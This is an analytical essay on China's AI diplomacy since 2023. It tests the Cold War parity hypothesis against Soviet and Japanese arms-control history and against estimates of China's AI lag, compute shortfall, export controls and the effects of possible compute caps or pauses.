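# China's AI diplomacy since 2023 as a test of the parity hypothesis

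## The parity hypothesis and the Soviet record behind it

China's AI diplomacy consists of the proposals, declarations and talks through which the Chinese government has tried, since 2023, to influence how states govern artificial intelligence. In October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. Two weeks later it joined the United States, Britain and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss those risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Throughout this period Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones under United States export controls, which restrict their access to advanced chips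 and chipmaking equipment.

The parity hypothesis, a line of reasoning from the Cold War, holds that a power trailing in a strategic technology refuses limits that would slow its catching up, and negotiates them only once it has reached parity, meaning rough equality with the leader in the capability a limit would cover. It suggests that China will accept only AI limits that don't slow its catching up. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, applies much the same reasoning to the present in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing is extremely unlikely to accept any meaningful constraint on its ability to close the gap. If he is right, American offers of such limits will fail for as long as China believes it can catch up, however well Washington drafts them. If he is wrong, Washington may be passing up limits that Beijing would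 accept.

The parity hypothesis concerns binding limits, which make a state do less than it otherwise would. Whether a limit is binding does not depend on its legal form, since a treaty can forbid something that nobody planned to do, while an informal understanding can stop a weapons programme. A declaratory commitment is a public statement of principle that requires no change of conduct and provides no means of checking. A trailing power can make many such commitments without contradicting the hypothesis.

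### Why a trailing power would refuse

The reasoning starts from the fact that if two states stop building weapons at the same moment, the one with more keeps its lead. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, and Moscow refused. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the failure mainly to the difficulty of checking compliance. In their appendix, however, they note that the Soviet Union had other objections, and that a freeze would have left it behind in numbers.

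A state that expects to grow stronger also has reason to delay bargaining, because it can hope for better terms when it has more to trade. During the Soviet missile build-up, Time reported that American advocates of arms control believed Moscow wanted parity so as not to negotiate from weakness. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, held that the strategic gap had largely closed and that this would make it easier for both sides to act on the arms race.

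A weak state may also fear inspection, because inspectors who come to count one kind of weapon see much else and could discover how weak it is. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because stocks of some war materials had run dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman found a similar worry in Moscow in 1986, when the head of the Soviet general staff told the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder of the Soviet divisions there. Neither Britain in 1932 nor the Soviet Union in 1986 was a trailing power racing to catch up. A government's fear of exposure depends on what it has to hide, so it can persist even after the government reaches parity.

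### The Soviet record, 1946 to 1972

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Andrei Gromyko answered five days later with a Soviet proposal. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The commission adopted its report at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss (1946), in a dispatch reprinted in *1946*, singled out the clause that no nation could veto the punishment of violations, which Baruch had insisted on and Gromyko still opposed. The Baruch Plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

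The case fits the hypothesis, though perhaps too easily. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. David Holloway relates in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Gromyko also said Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons. Historians at the Department of Energy stress Moscow's unwillingness to surrender its veto, but a government that could lose a vote by ten to nothing would have valued its veto with or without a bomb. In November Stalin approved a counter-proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser had warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. As this case shows, a trailing power can propose ambitious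 controls while it builds as fast as it can.

The Soviet Union continued to refuse American proposals through the 1950s. It rejected Dwight Eisenhower's offer of mutual overflights in 1955 and, in 1957, his proposals to end nuclear tests and the production of bomb material under inspection. A halt to production would have preserved the American lead in material. However, the Soviets objected to mandatory inspection of test sites on the grounds that it amounted to espionage.

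The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 does not fit a crude version of the hypothesis, because the Soviet Union was still behind when it agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty did not ban underground tests. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the two sides had agreed in principle to some inspections of underground events, but the Americans wanted more than the Soviets would allow. Both countries then tested underground more than before, and the Soviet missile force kept growing. The treaty restricted where Soviet scientists could test, but it did not cap the number of missiles or warheads the country could build. So a trailing power may sign an agreement that does not limit the capability in which it is trying to catch up. Moscow had done something similar in 1959, when it accepted on-site inspections under the Antarctic Treaty that could reveal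 nothing about its forces at home.

This refinement rescues the hypothesis but also makes it harder to refute. After the fact, one can nearly always find a reason why a limit did not hurt the state that accepted it. If acceptance counts as proof that the limit was harmless, no case can count against the hypothesis. An analyst therefore has to establish first, from other evidence, whether a limit would have constrained the state. Such evidence includes what the state was building at the time and what it would have had to stop.

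Another account of 1963 has nothing to do with rankings. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first impetus to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which shook the leaders on both sides. McGuire agrees. He writes that the nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, and that nine months after it the two governments had the test ban and an agreement on a hotline.

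Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's refusal to set a date for arms talks in 1967 is harder to interpret than summaries of the Cold War tend to suggest. President Lyndon Johnson met him that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, and pressed him to schedule talks on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. Over lunch, Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limiting offensive and defensive weapons together. The State Department's executive secretary, Read, wrote in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* that Kosygin saw offensive weapons, not ABMs, as the root of the trouble and said the Vietnam War and the Middle East had to come first. Putting Vietnam first was linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another.

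Soviet inferiority does not come up in Read's summary, but Kosygin would have been unlikely to admit it to Johnson even if he felt it. His complaint about offensive weapons fits the hypothesis, since a cap on defences alone would have preserved the American lead in missiles. But Johnson assured him the same afternoon that the talks would cover offensive weapons too, and Kosygin still did not commit, perhaps partly because his government was undecided. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated to an American official that there had been a long debate in Moscow, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive (1967).

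A year later Kosygin agreed. On 21 June 1968 he wrote that he hoped for a more concrete exchange of views before long, and on 27 June he accepted Johnson's proposal to announce talks on 1 July, as the State Department's editors record. The Vietnam War was still going on, but whatever part it had played in 1967, it no longer prevented talks. This is better evidence for the parity hypothesis than anything Kosygin said at Glassboro. On the day of the announcement, the ABC correspondent Bill Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, already attributed the Soviet decision to "a fact of military logistics".

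In late 1968 the Soviet Union was close to parity with the United States only in intercontinental missiles, and it had not yet reached parity there. *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968), a US intelligence estimate from October of that year now available from the State Department, counted about 900 operational Soviet launchers for these missiles and projected that the force would outnumber the American one by 1970. The Soviets had only begun to narrow the gap in submarine missiles, where they might draw roughly level by the mid-1970s, and they remained inferior in heavy bombers.

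The same analysts saw other motives. Strategic weapons took about half of Soviet military spending, and the analysts thought economic considerations were almost certainly among the main reasons for agreeing to talk. They also thought Soviet leaders feared that a new American submarine missile, a new land-based missile and an ABM system would together erode the position the Soviet Union had just won. On that reading, Soviet leaders agreed to talk because they expected their position to worsen if they waited. That motive is different from parity, because it could also move a state that is well behind and expects to fall further back. CIA analysts had made this argument about the Soviet Union when it still trailed, judging that it probably hoped arms control would at least keep the strategic gap from widening.

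The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and a change of president in Washington delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 they produced two agreements, together called SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, and the Interim Agreement capped launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Neither agreement restricted missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets. The United States had tested these during the delay, and the reference article *SALT Treaties* puts its lead over the Soviet Union at five years. The two governments thus capped the weapons they held in similar numbers and did not limit the technology in which one of them led. The parity hypothesis would predict this result, but the leading side's wish to keep its advantage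 would also explain it.

*Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, another reference article, lists three changes that had cleared the way for talks by 1968: a better political climate after the Cuban crisis, spy satellites that made on-site inspection unnecessary, and the erosion of American superiority. These changes came within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from a single success which one mattered most. The article describes the earlier deadlock as mutual, since the Americans were unwilling to give up their lead and the Soviets were unwilling to negotiate except as equals. Parity therefore changed what Washington was ready to offer as well as what Moscow was ready to accept.

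Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the SALT I agreement possible. SALT I closely resembled the freeze that had failed in 1964, except that the Americans dropped their demand for inspections and the limits moved from missiles to silos and submarines, which satellites could count. Parity cannot explain why the limits moved, but Moscow also disliked the numbers in 1964, and satellites cannot explain that objection.

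### Japan in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear counterexample. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to hold their battleships and other capital ships to a ratio of 5:5:3, so Japan, the trailing power, accepted a binding limit that kept it in third place. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty and its London successor with suppressing competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

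Historians usually say Japan accepted the lower ratio because it could not afford to keep up with American shipyards in an unrestricted race, and because the United States and Britain promised in return not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. If that is right, waiting would have weakened Japan's position, and it gained a concession by signing. Japan also ran little risk of exposing military secrets, because the treaty needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and British, French and American officials all thought that spies or reporters would notice one being built. American officials welcomed the lack of inspections because they feared that Japanese visitors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

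In the 1930s Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and left the treaty system. But by then the agreement had held for over a decade, which shows that parity is not a precondition for a binding limit. The parity hypothesis survives only as a narrower claim about trailing powers that expect to close the gap. China appears to be one. McGuire puts its lag in AI at eight months and thinks Beijing believes it can catch up.

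### Why limits are rare anyway

States have armed largely without agreed limits throughout history, so a Chinese refusal to accept limits would be unsurprising even if the parity hypothesis were false. Refusals by trailing powers would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis if other states commonly accepted limits.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 study defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. This cooperation requires a shared interest, such as avoiding a war neither side wants, but not equality. Governments have also used arms limits to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and finds that the Nixon administration combined several of them in negotiating the ABM Treaty. A trailing power has to judge how far the leader's proposal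 is meant to gain an advantage, and its suspicion may be reasonable.

Coe and Vaynman offer the most developed explanation. Their puzzle is that arming costs money, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that gives each what it would get from the race without the expense. In their model one state, B, may arm. The other, A, may make B an offer over whatever they dispute or take costly action against it, such as counter-arming or war. Under a deal B refrains from arming and A makes more generous offers in return. If B admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

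δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

An attempt to arm costs B k, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two sides save by having a deal. W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has armed, V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most that A can offer B for keeping the deal, weighted by the chance that cheating is discovered. If A has good spies and satellites, τ is high and the deal can hold.

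If A's own means of monitoring are not good enough, B can raise transparency (τ) by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point A would do better to use that knowledge than to honour the deal. B will not open up that far. A deal with inspection therefore needs enough openness to reassure A but not so much that it endangers B, and often no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It explains why the Soviet Union, which had rough parity by SALT I, accepted intrusive inspection of its missile plants only in 1987, in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after both sides had found methods that gave away less. The parity hypothesis does not explain this delay.

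The model also points to a weakness in the parity hypothesis. A rising state's better prospects do not by themselves give it a reason to refuse a deal, because the leader can compensate it with concessions. A Chinese demand for looser export controls might therefore be a request for compensation rather than a pretext for refusing. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about American believers in nuclear superiority, who should still have wanted it at the lowest cost. Concessions will not secure a deal when neither side can check or trust the other, and that problem would remain after China caught up. It may be severe for AI, because an AI model is much more like a cyber weapon than a warship. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, since a warship is large and does not resemble anything civilian.

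Gan goes further and gives a reason to think that parity makes agreements harder to keep. He models a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower six months behind. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If it had as much compute (chips and computing time) as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Still, they raise the possibility that if China reached parity, it would be more willing to sign a limit, but both sides would find the limit harder to enforce.

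### Four questions for each case

The Soviet and Japanese cases suggest what to ask about each episode of China's AI diplomacy.

1. What did China accept or refuse? Its own proposals belong in the answer, as Stalin's did in 1946, and so do abstentions.
2. Would the limit have bound China, in the capability where it was trying to catch up? The answer has to come from evidence about Chinese AI development and not from the fact that China signed.
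3. Did anyone offer a binding alternative? If nobody did, a Chinese signature on a declaration tells us nothing about what China would have refused. An offer also has to be one that its author could live with. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately found the inspections in their own 1964 freeze proposal unacceptable, and Washington sometimes proposed inspections because it was confident that Moscow would refuse.
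4. What would each rival explanation have predicted? If verification is the obstacle, China should refuse inspectors whether it is behind or level, and accept limits that others can check from outside. If it takes a crisis, Chinese positions should move after a serious accident or a near miss. If China is holding out for a price, they should soften when Washington offers something on export controls. On the parity hypothesis they should depend on the gap: Chinese officials would sign what leaves their developers free, refuse what would slow them down, and become readier to discuss real constraints as the American lead shrinks.

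## How far China trails and which limits would slow its catching up

China has trailed the United States in frontier AI since 2023 by nearly every published measure. Estimates of the lag range from two to fourteen months, partly because they measure different things and partly because the lag has changed. The relevant estimate for each Chinese decision is therefore the one for the date it was made.

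### The lag in months

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single capability score. For any given day, its researchers take the best Chinese model so far and count how long ago an American model first reached its score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a seven-month American lead based on Epoch AI's figure, so his number is not an independent measurement. He expects governments' incentives to depend sensitively on the size of the lead.

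American government evaluators made a second estimate of China's lag, slightly longer than the first. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) used a method from the study of school exams. The method gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − δ. On this scale DeepSeek's model scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. McGuire also uses a figure of eight months.

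DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only two months, but the company chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two unpublished tests. On a public set of advanced science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent, close to the 96 percent scored by GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. A percentage gap shrinks when both sides approach full marks, even if the lag in months stays the same. This also affects the claim in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

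Two other comparisons from 2026 measure China's lag only indirectly. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most leading Chinese models are open, but some are not, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was released only as a paid service. The other comparison is a joint British and American test of hacking ability, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best American models did so six and seven times. On a separate set of 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of its target, which the leading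 models did in 20 cases on average. These results don't convert neatly into months, but they suggest that China could be close to the frontier in general ability and still well short of parity in hacking, the skill that a limit on cyber capabilities would cover.

Estimates from the end of 2026 are close to Epoch AI's earlier average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

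### The lag at the date of each case

When China published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later, no Chinese model matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. By Epoch AI's method, the lag was at least seven months on both dates and still growing. Scientific American, citing Stanford University's AI Index, also reports that the leading Chinese models in 2023 were nearly 20 percentage points behind the top American one on one benchmark. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. Chinese officials attended the Geneva talks that same month, when the gap was at or near its widest.

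It is less clear how far China trailed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. Scientific American reports Stanford's finding that the American lead in model quality had disappeared, but in Epoch AI's series the lead never fell below four months. Two months after the statement, DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The gap had probably narrowed a good deal since May 2024, though it had not closed.

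If the parity hypothesis is right and China's positions follow the gap, they should have moved most between mid-2024 and early 2025. They should have moved rather little since then, because most estimates for 2026 put the gap at six to eight months.

That assumes Chinese leaders see the gap as foreign evaluators do, and they may not. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports that China has almost caught up, but Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. Perceptions in Washington also differ from benchmark results. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as about to catch up although evaluations consistently show it behind.

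### Compute and export controls

China is much further behind in compute than in models. 80,000 Hours gives the United States roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power, which would put China at about 6 percent of the American level. McGuire's figure of about 2 percent is lower because it covers only the computing power that China will produce this year, relative to that of American firms. Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so they have more compute than their own industry can supply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined. Zhipu and MiniMax are fairly small, and the gap with a giant such as Alibaba would probably be narrower.

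Export controls are one cause of this shortage. The United States introduced the present system in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. American companies need a licence to sell the restricted chips and equipment to China, and the rules also cover many foreign products that rely on American technology. McGuire thinks the controls have materially slowed China, but he says Chinese firms can get around them by buying some American chips legally, renting others through cloud services abroad, smuggling chips through third countries, or making their own with American chipmaking technology.

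According to McGuire, Chinese companies and government leaders have repeatedly called the controls the single biggest constraint on the country's AI development. The complaint makes sense because, according to Epoch AI, developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than for the final training of a model. A company short of chips can therefore test fewer ideas, and it must also train smaller models and serve fewer customers.

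Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall by reproducing American methods and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if their developers could not follow American developers so closely.

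Beijing sees export controls as a limit on AI that already exists and restricts only China. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Few of the safety measures the two governments might discuss would affect China's progress as much, so it is unsurprising that Chinese officials bring up chips when Americans want to talk about safety.

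### Whom each limit would slow

A limit can preserve or narrow the gap between two countries, and its strictness is a poor guide to which it will do. The table sorts seven kinds of limit by their effect on the gap if everyone complies.

| Limit | Effect on the follower | Effect on the leader | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | None | None | Unchanged |
| Ban on one use of AI | Gives up that use | Gives up that use | Unchanged elsewhere |
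| Testing and reporting duties | Some delay | Some delay, often earlier | Little change |
| Capability ceiling above both | None until it reaches the ceiling | Stops there first | Closes |
| Mutual freeze | Stops | Stops | Fixed |
| Compute cap | Depends on the level | Slows if it uses more than the cap | Narrows if only the leader exceeds the cap |
| Restraint by the leader alone | Has less to copy | Slows or stops | Narrows |

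Safety-testing requirements can slow the follower more than the leader. ChinaTalk considers a rule under which American developers would hold finished models back for another six months of safety tests. Their research would continue in the meantime, while Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Secrecy would also complicate any arrangement in which each country tested the other's models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that testers would need proof that they had been given the right model, and the procedure would have to be secure for both sides.

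The effect of a compute cap depends on where negotiators set it. By a cap, Finke means a limit on the compute used to train any one model. Progress would continue under such a cap, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking and that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max. For American models of 2025, it estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. It labels all of these estimates speculative except the one for Kimi. If they are roughly right, a cap of 3 × 10²⁵ in 2025 would have ruled out both American models and allowed both Chinese ones, while a cap of 10²⁴ would have ruled out all four. Even the higher cap would have left American companies with far more compute than Chinese ones for experiments and for serving customers.

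China might still refuse a cap that favoured it because it objected to the inspections. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors would visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They would then have to check that the chips were not being used for a forbidden training run. Even fairly small data centres might need monitoring, since a developer could spread a large run over many sites. Counting China's chips could also reveal how many had been smuggled in, and so show Washington where its export controls were failing. A refusal on those grounds would be closer to Soviet objections to inspection than to the behaviour the parity hypothesis predicts.

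A capability ceiling could forbid models beyond a level that neither country had yet reached. If both complied, the leader would reach the ceiling first and have to stop, and the follower would eventually draw level. Such a ceiling could severely restrict future AI and still give the trailing power the parity it wants.

### How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

If only the leader holds back, the follower seems to benefit even more, but how much depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest that anyone weighing a slowdown ask instead what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources.

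Gan's model makes the same distinction. Each month the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, while copying from the leader closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap is left. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Take a follower that has been keeping pace six months behind. If all its progress came from its own research, it would draw level in six months. If copying supplied about four fifths of that progress, it would need twelve, because the less the leader is ahead, the less there is to copy. The formula implies that such a follower would close roughly 70 percent of the gap in the first six months and need another six for the rest.

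The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates how much of the follower's initial progress must come from copying for the two to be consistent. His full calibration gives 81 percent. The simpler formula above gives 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. He also assumes that AI can already automate machine learning engineering when the leader stops, that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would double without American work to follow, which also implies heavy dependence but does not confirm Gan's percentage.

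The 4.4-month figure for a follower with as much compute as the leader comes from a variant in which Gan switches copying off, so the follower advances only through its own research. It needs less than six months because it makes the same progress with more compute than the leader had at the time. In an intermediate case, where the follower's own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's pace instead of 13 percent, it needs 7.6 months. Export controls therefore also affect how much China would gain if American developers stopped.

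The leader can keep some of its lead by slowing down instead of stopping. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Keeping that minimum pace would take less than 1 percent of the leader's compute in his calibration, down from 50 percent at full speed, although the lead would shrink. ChinaTalk similarly expects that if American companies' compute or methods were restricted, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

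If both countries freeze, a follower that complies stays six months behind for as long as the freeze lasts, whereas a leader that stopped alone would lose its whole lead within a year. The threat of cheating grows during the freeze because both countries keep adding compute. The time a secret Chinese-style programme would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Gan's example assumes that compute grows at the same rate on both sides, so it does not cover the possibility that China uses a freeze to catch up in chip production. If it did, China would still be behind in models when the freeze ended, but much better placed to close the gap. A government that thought chips were its main weakness might therefore object to a long freeze less than the parity hypothesis suggests.

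A follower that catches up while the leader is paused may also fail to stay ahead. Gan considers a follower that advances secretly throughout a leader's 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. After the pause, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. China could therefore catch up in models while remaining far from parity in compute.

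A trailing power that cared only about catching up would therefore have reason to accept some strict limits. It should welcome restraint by the leader alone. If the inspections were tolerable, it could also sign a ceiling above both sides' current levels or a compute cap that left its own training runs untouched. It should refuse a cap low enough to shrink its own models, and a freeze at current levels unless it expected to gain enough in chips during the freeze. So the hypothesis does not predict that China will refuse every limit. But the American government has the opposite incentives and is least likely to offer the strict limits that would suit China best.

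## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the proposals that followed

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum. The forum gathers governments that take part in China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, so most of the audience came from developing countries. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. One of the Initiative's clauses plainly concerns such controls, but officials are unlikely to have written the text overnight in reply, and China had already faced US chip controls for a year.

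### What the text would restrain, and whom

The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) contains eleven proposals, most of which combine several requests. The table sorts the most important requests by who would have to change and who would gain.

| Request | Who would have to change | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by level of risk; AI that people can review, monitor and trace | All developers | The public |
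| AI always under human control | All developers | The public |
| Prudence with military AI | All states, "especially major countries" | Possible targets |
| Respect for local law and sovereignty when selling AI abroad | Exporters of AI | Governments that import it |
| No exclusive groups, "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | The United States and its partners | China |
| AI available on open-source terms | Developers of closed models | Developers who want to build on them |
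| Equal rights to develop AI; aid and a greater say for developing countries | Donors | Countries that are behind |

The duties for developers come closest to safety regulation. China asks for a testing system based on risk levels and wants developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable. It also asks for privacy laws, ethics reviews and safeguards against discrimination. Some of these requirements would be demanding if governments applied them strictly, since no developer can yet fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. But China leaves each government to decide how strict to be. China's own rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, already required security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence opinion, so Chinese developers would have had to do little new.

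China lists human control among these duties but does not define it. It calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military AI but does not name any weapon or use that states should give up.

The clause on monopolies and coercive measures would have had a much more definite effect. To comply, the United States, which the clause does not name, would have had to drop its controls on the supply of AI chips. Chinese developers would then have gained compute, which they badly lacked. They would also have benefited from the request for open-source AI, because GPT-4 was closed and none of them could yet match it.

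The Initiative sets no ceiling on what models may do or how much compute a developer may use, and it has no deadline or role for inspectors. China wants countries to proceed gradually and decide by consensus, which would let any government block a rule it disliked, much as the veto did for Moscow in 1946. China supports discussions at the United Nations about a body to govern AI but does not describe that body's powers. Apart from the demand that Washington lift its controls, the Initiative is a declaratory commitment.

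It is a little surprising that China did not ask for a ceiling, because one just above GPT-4 would have favoured its developers, and the Soviet Union had proposed ambitious controls when it was behind. Beijing may not have wanted inspectors in its data centres, may have expected Washington to refuse, or may have thought that the ceiling would bind its own developers too soon. The simplest explanation is that China wanted AI to develop faster, which it has asked for in most of its later proposals.

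### Beijing's own case

Chinese officials first present the Initiative as a matter of sovereign equality, not as a plan for catching up. At the September 2025 launch of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, Ma (2025) argued in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* that every country has a right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or wealth. He said that governance could not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations", and he wanted the United Nations to be its main channel. The United Nations suits this argument because each state has one vote in the General Assembly and needs no invitation. By contrast, the British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley, where China's delegate used much of the Initiative's wording.

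Ma also warned against "overstretching" the concept of national security. This is a standard Chinese complaint about American technology policy, since Washington justifies its chip controls on security grounds.

The other half of the case is about development. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, argues that many countries in the Global South need AI for health care, farming and disaster prevention more urgently than they need debates about frontier models. Xiao, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns, but counts export controls on chips among the barriers creating new digital divides and argues that governance should not become a tool of technological containment. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from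 Fudan University, adds that such controls can limit the choices of smaller countries that are not party to the rivalry.

This argument has a good deal of merit, and people outside China make parts of it too. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. A country with no large data centres would benefit little directly from a cap on training runs it could never afford, but it could use training courses and cheap models straight away.

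But the argument treats very different countries as if they were in the same position. Although China and Lesotho are both behind the United States in AI, looser chip controls would help China far more, because it has developers ready to use thousands of advanced chips. When Chinese officials speak for the developing world on this issue, they are also asking for what their own industry most wants.

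### Would a leader have written it differently?

The Initiative can easily be read as a trailing power's programme, since China asks the leader to share its technology and to stop withholding chips. We can test that reading by comparing the Initiative with the leader's own text, the General Assembly's first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the United States led in March 2024. China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on helping countries build their AI capacity. Ma notes that it also passed by consensus.

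Like the Initiative, the American resolution calls for safe systems and help for developing countries, and it proposes no ceiling. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so neither government gave anything up by supporting the other's. Most of the Initiative is therefore language that leaders and followers can both use. The American resolution leaves out the Initiative's attack on unilateral coercive measures and its general call for open-source AI. If China's position as a follower shaped the Initiative, its influence is clearest in those passages.

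China's conduct in a field where it leads supports this. It is the main producer of gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and other electronics, and has required licences to export them since August 2023. Two months later, it condemned unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Beijing would no doubt distinguish its licences from American controls, but it seems to object less to export controls in general than to those that hold China back.

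The United States, which leads in AI, has also shown little enthusiasm for the United Nations, China's preferred venue. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A country that is ahead has less to gain from a forum where it has one vote among 193. It is less clear whether China would take the same view if it were ahead, since it has other reasons to like the United Nations, including many friendly governments there and a permanent seat on the Security Council.

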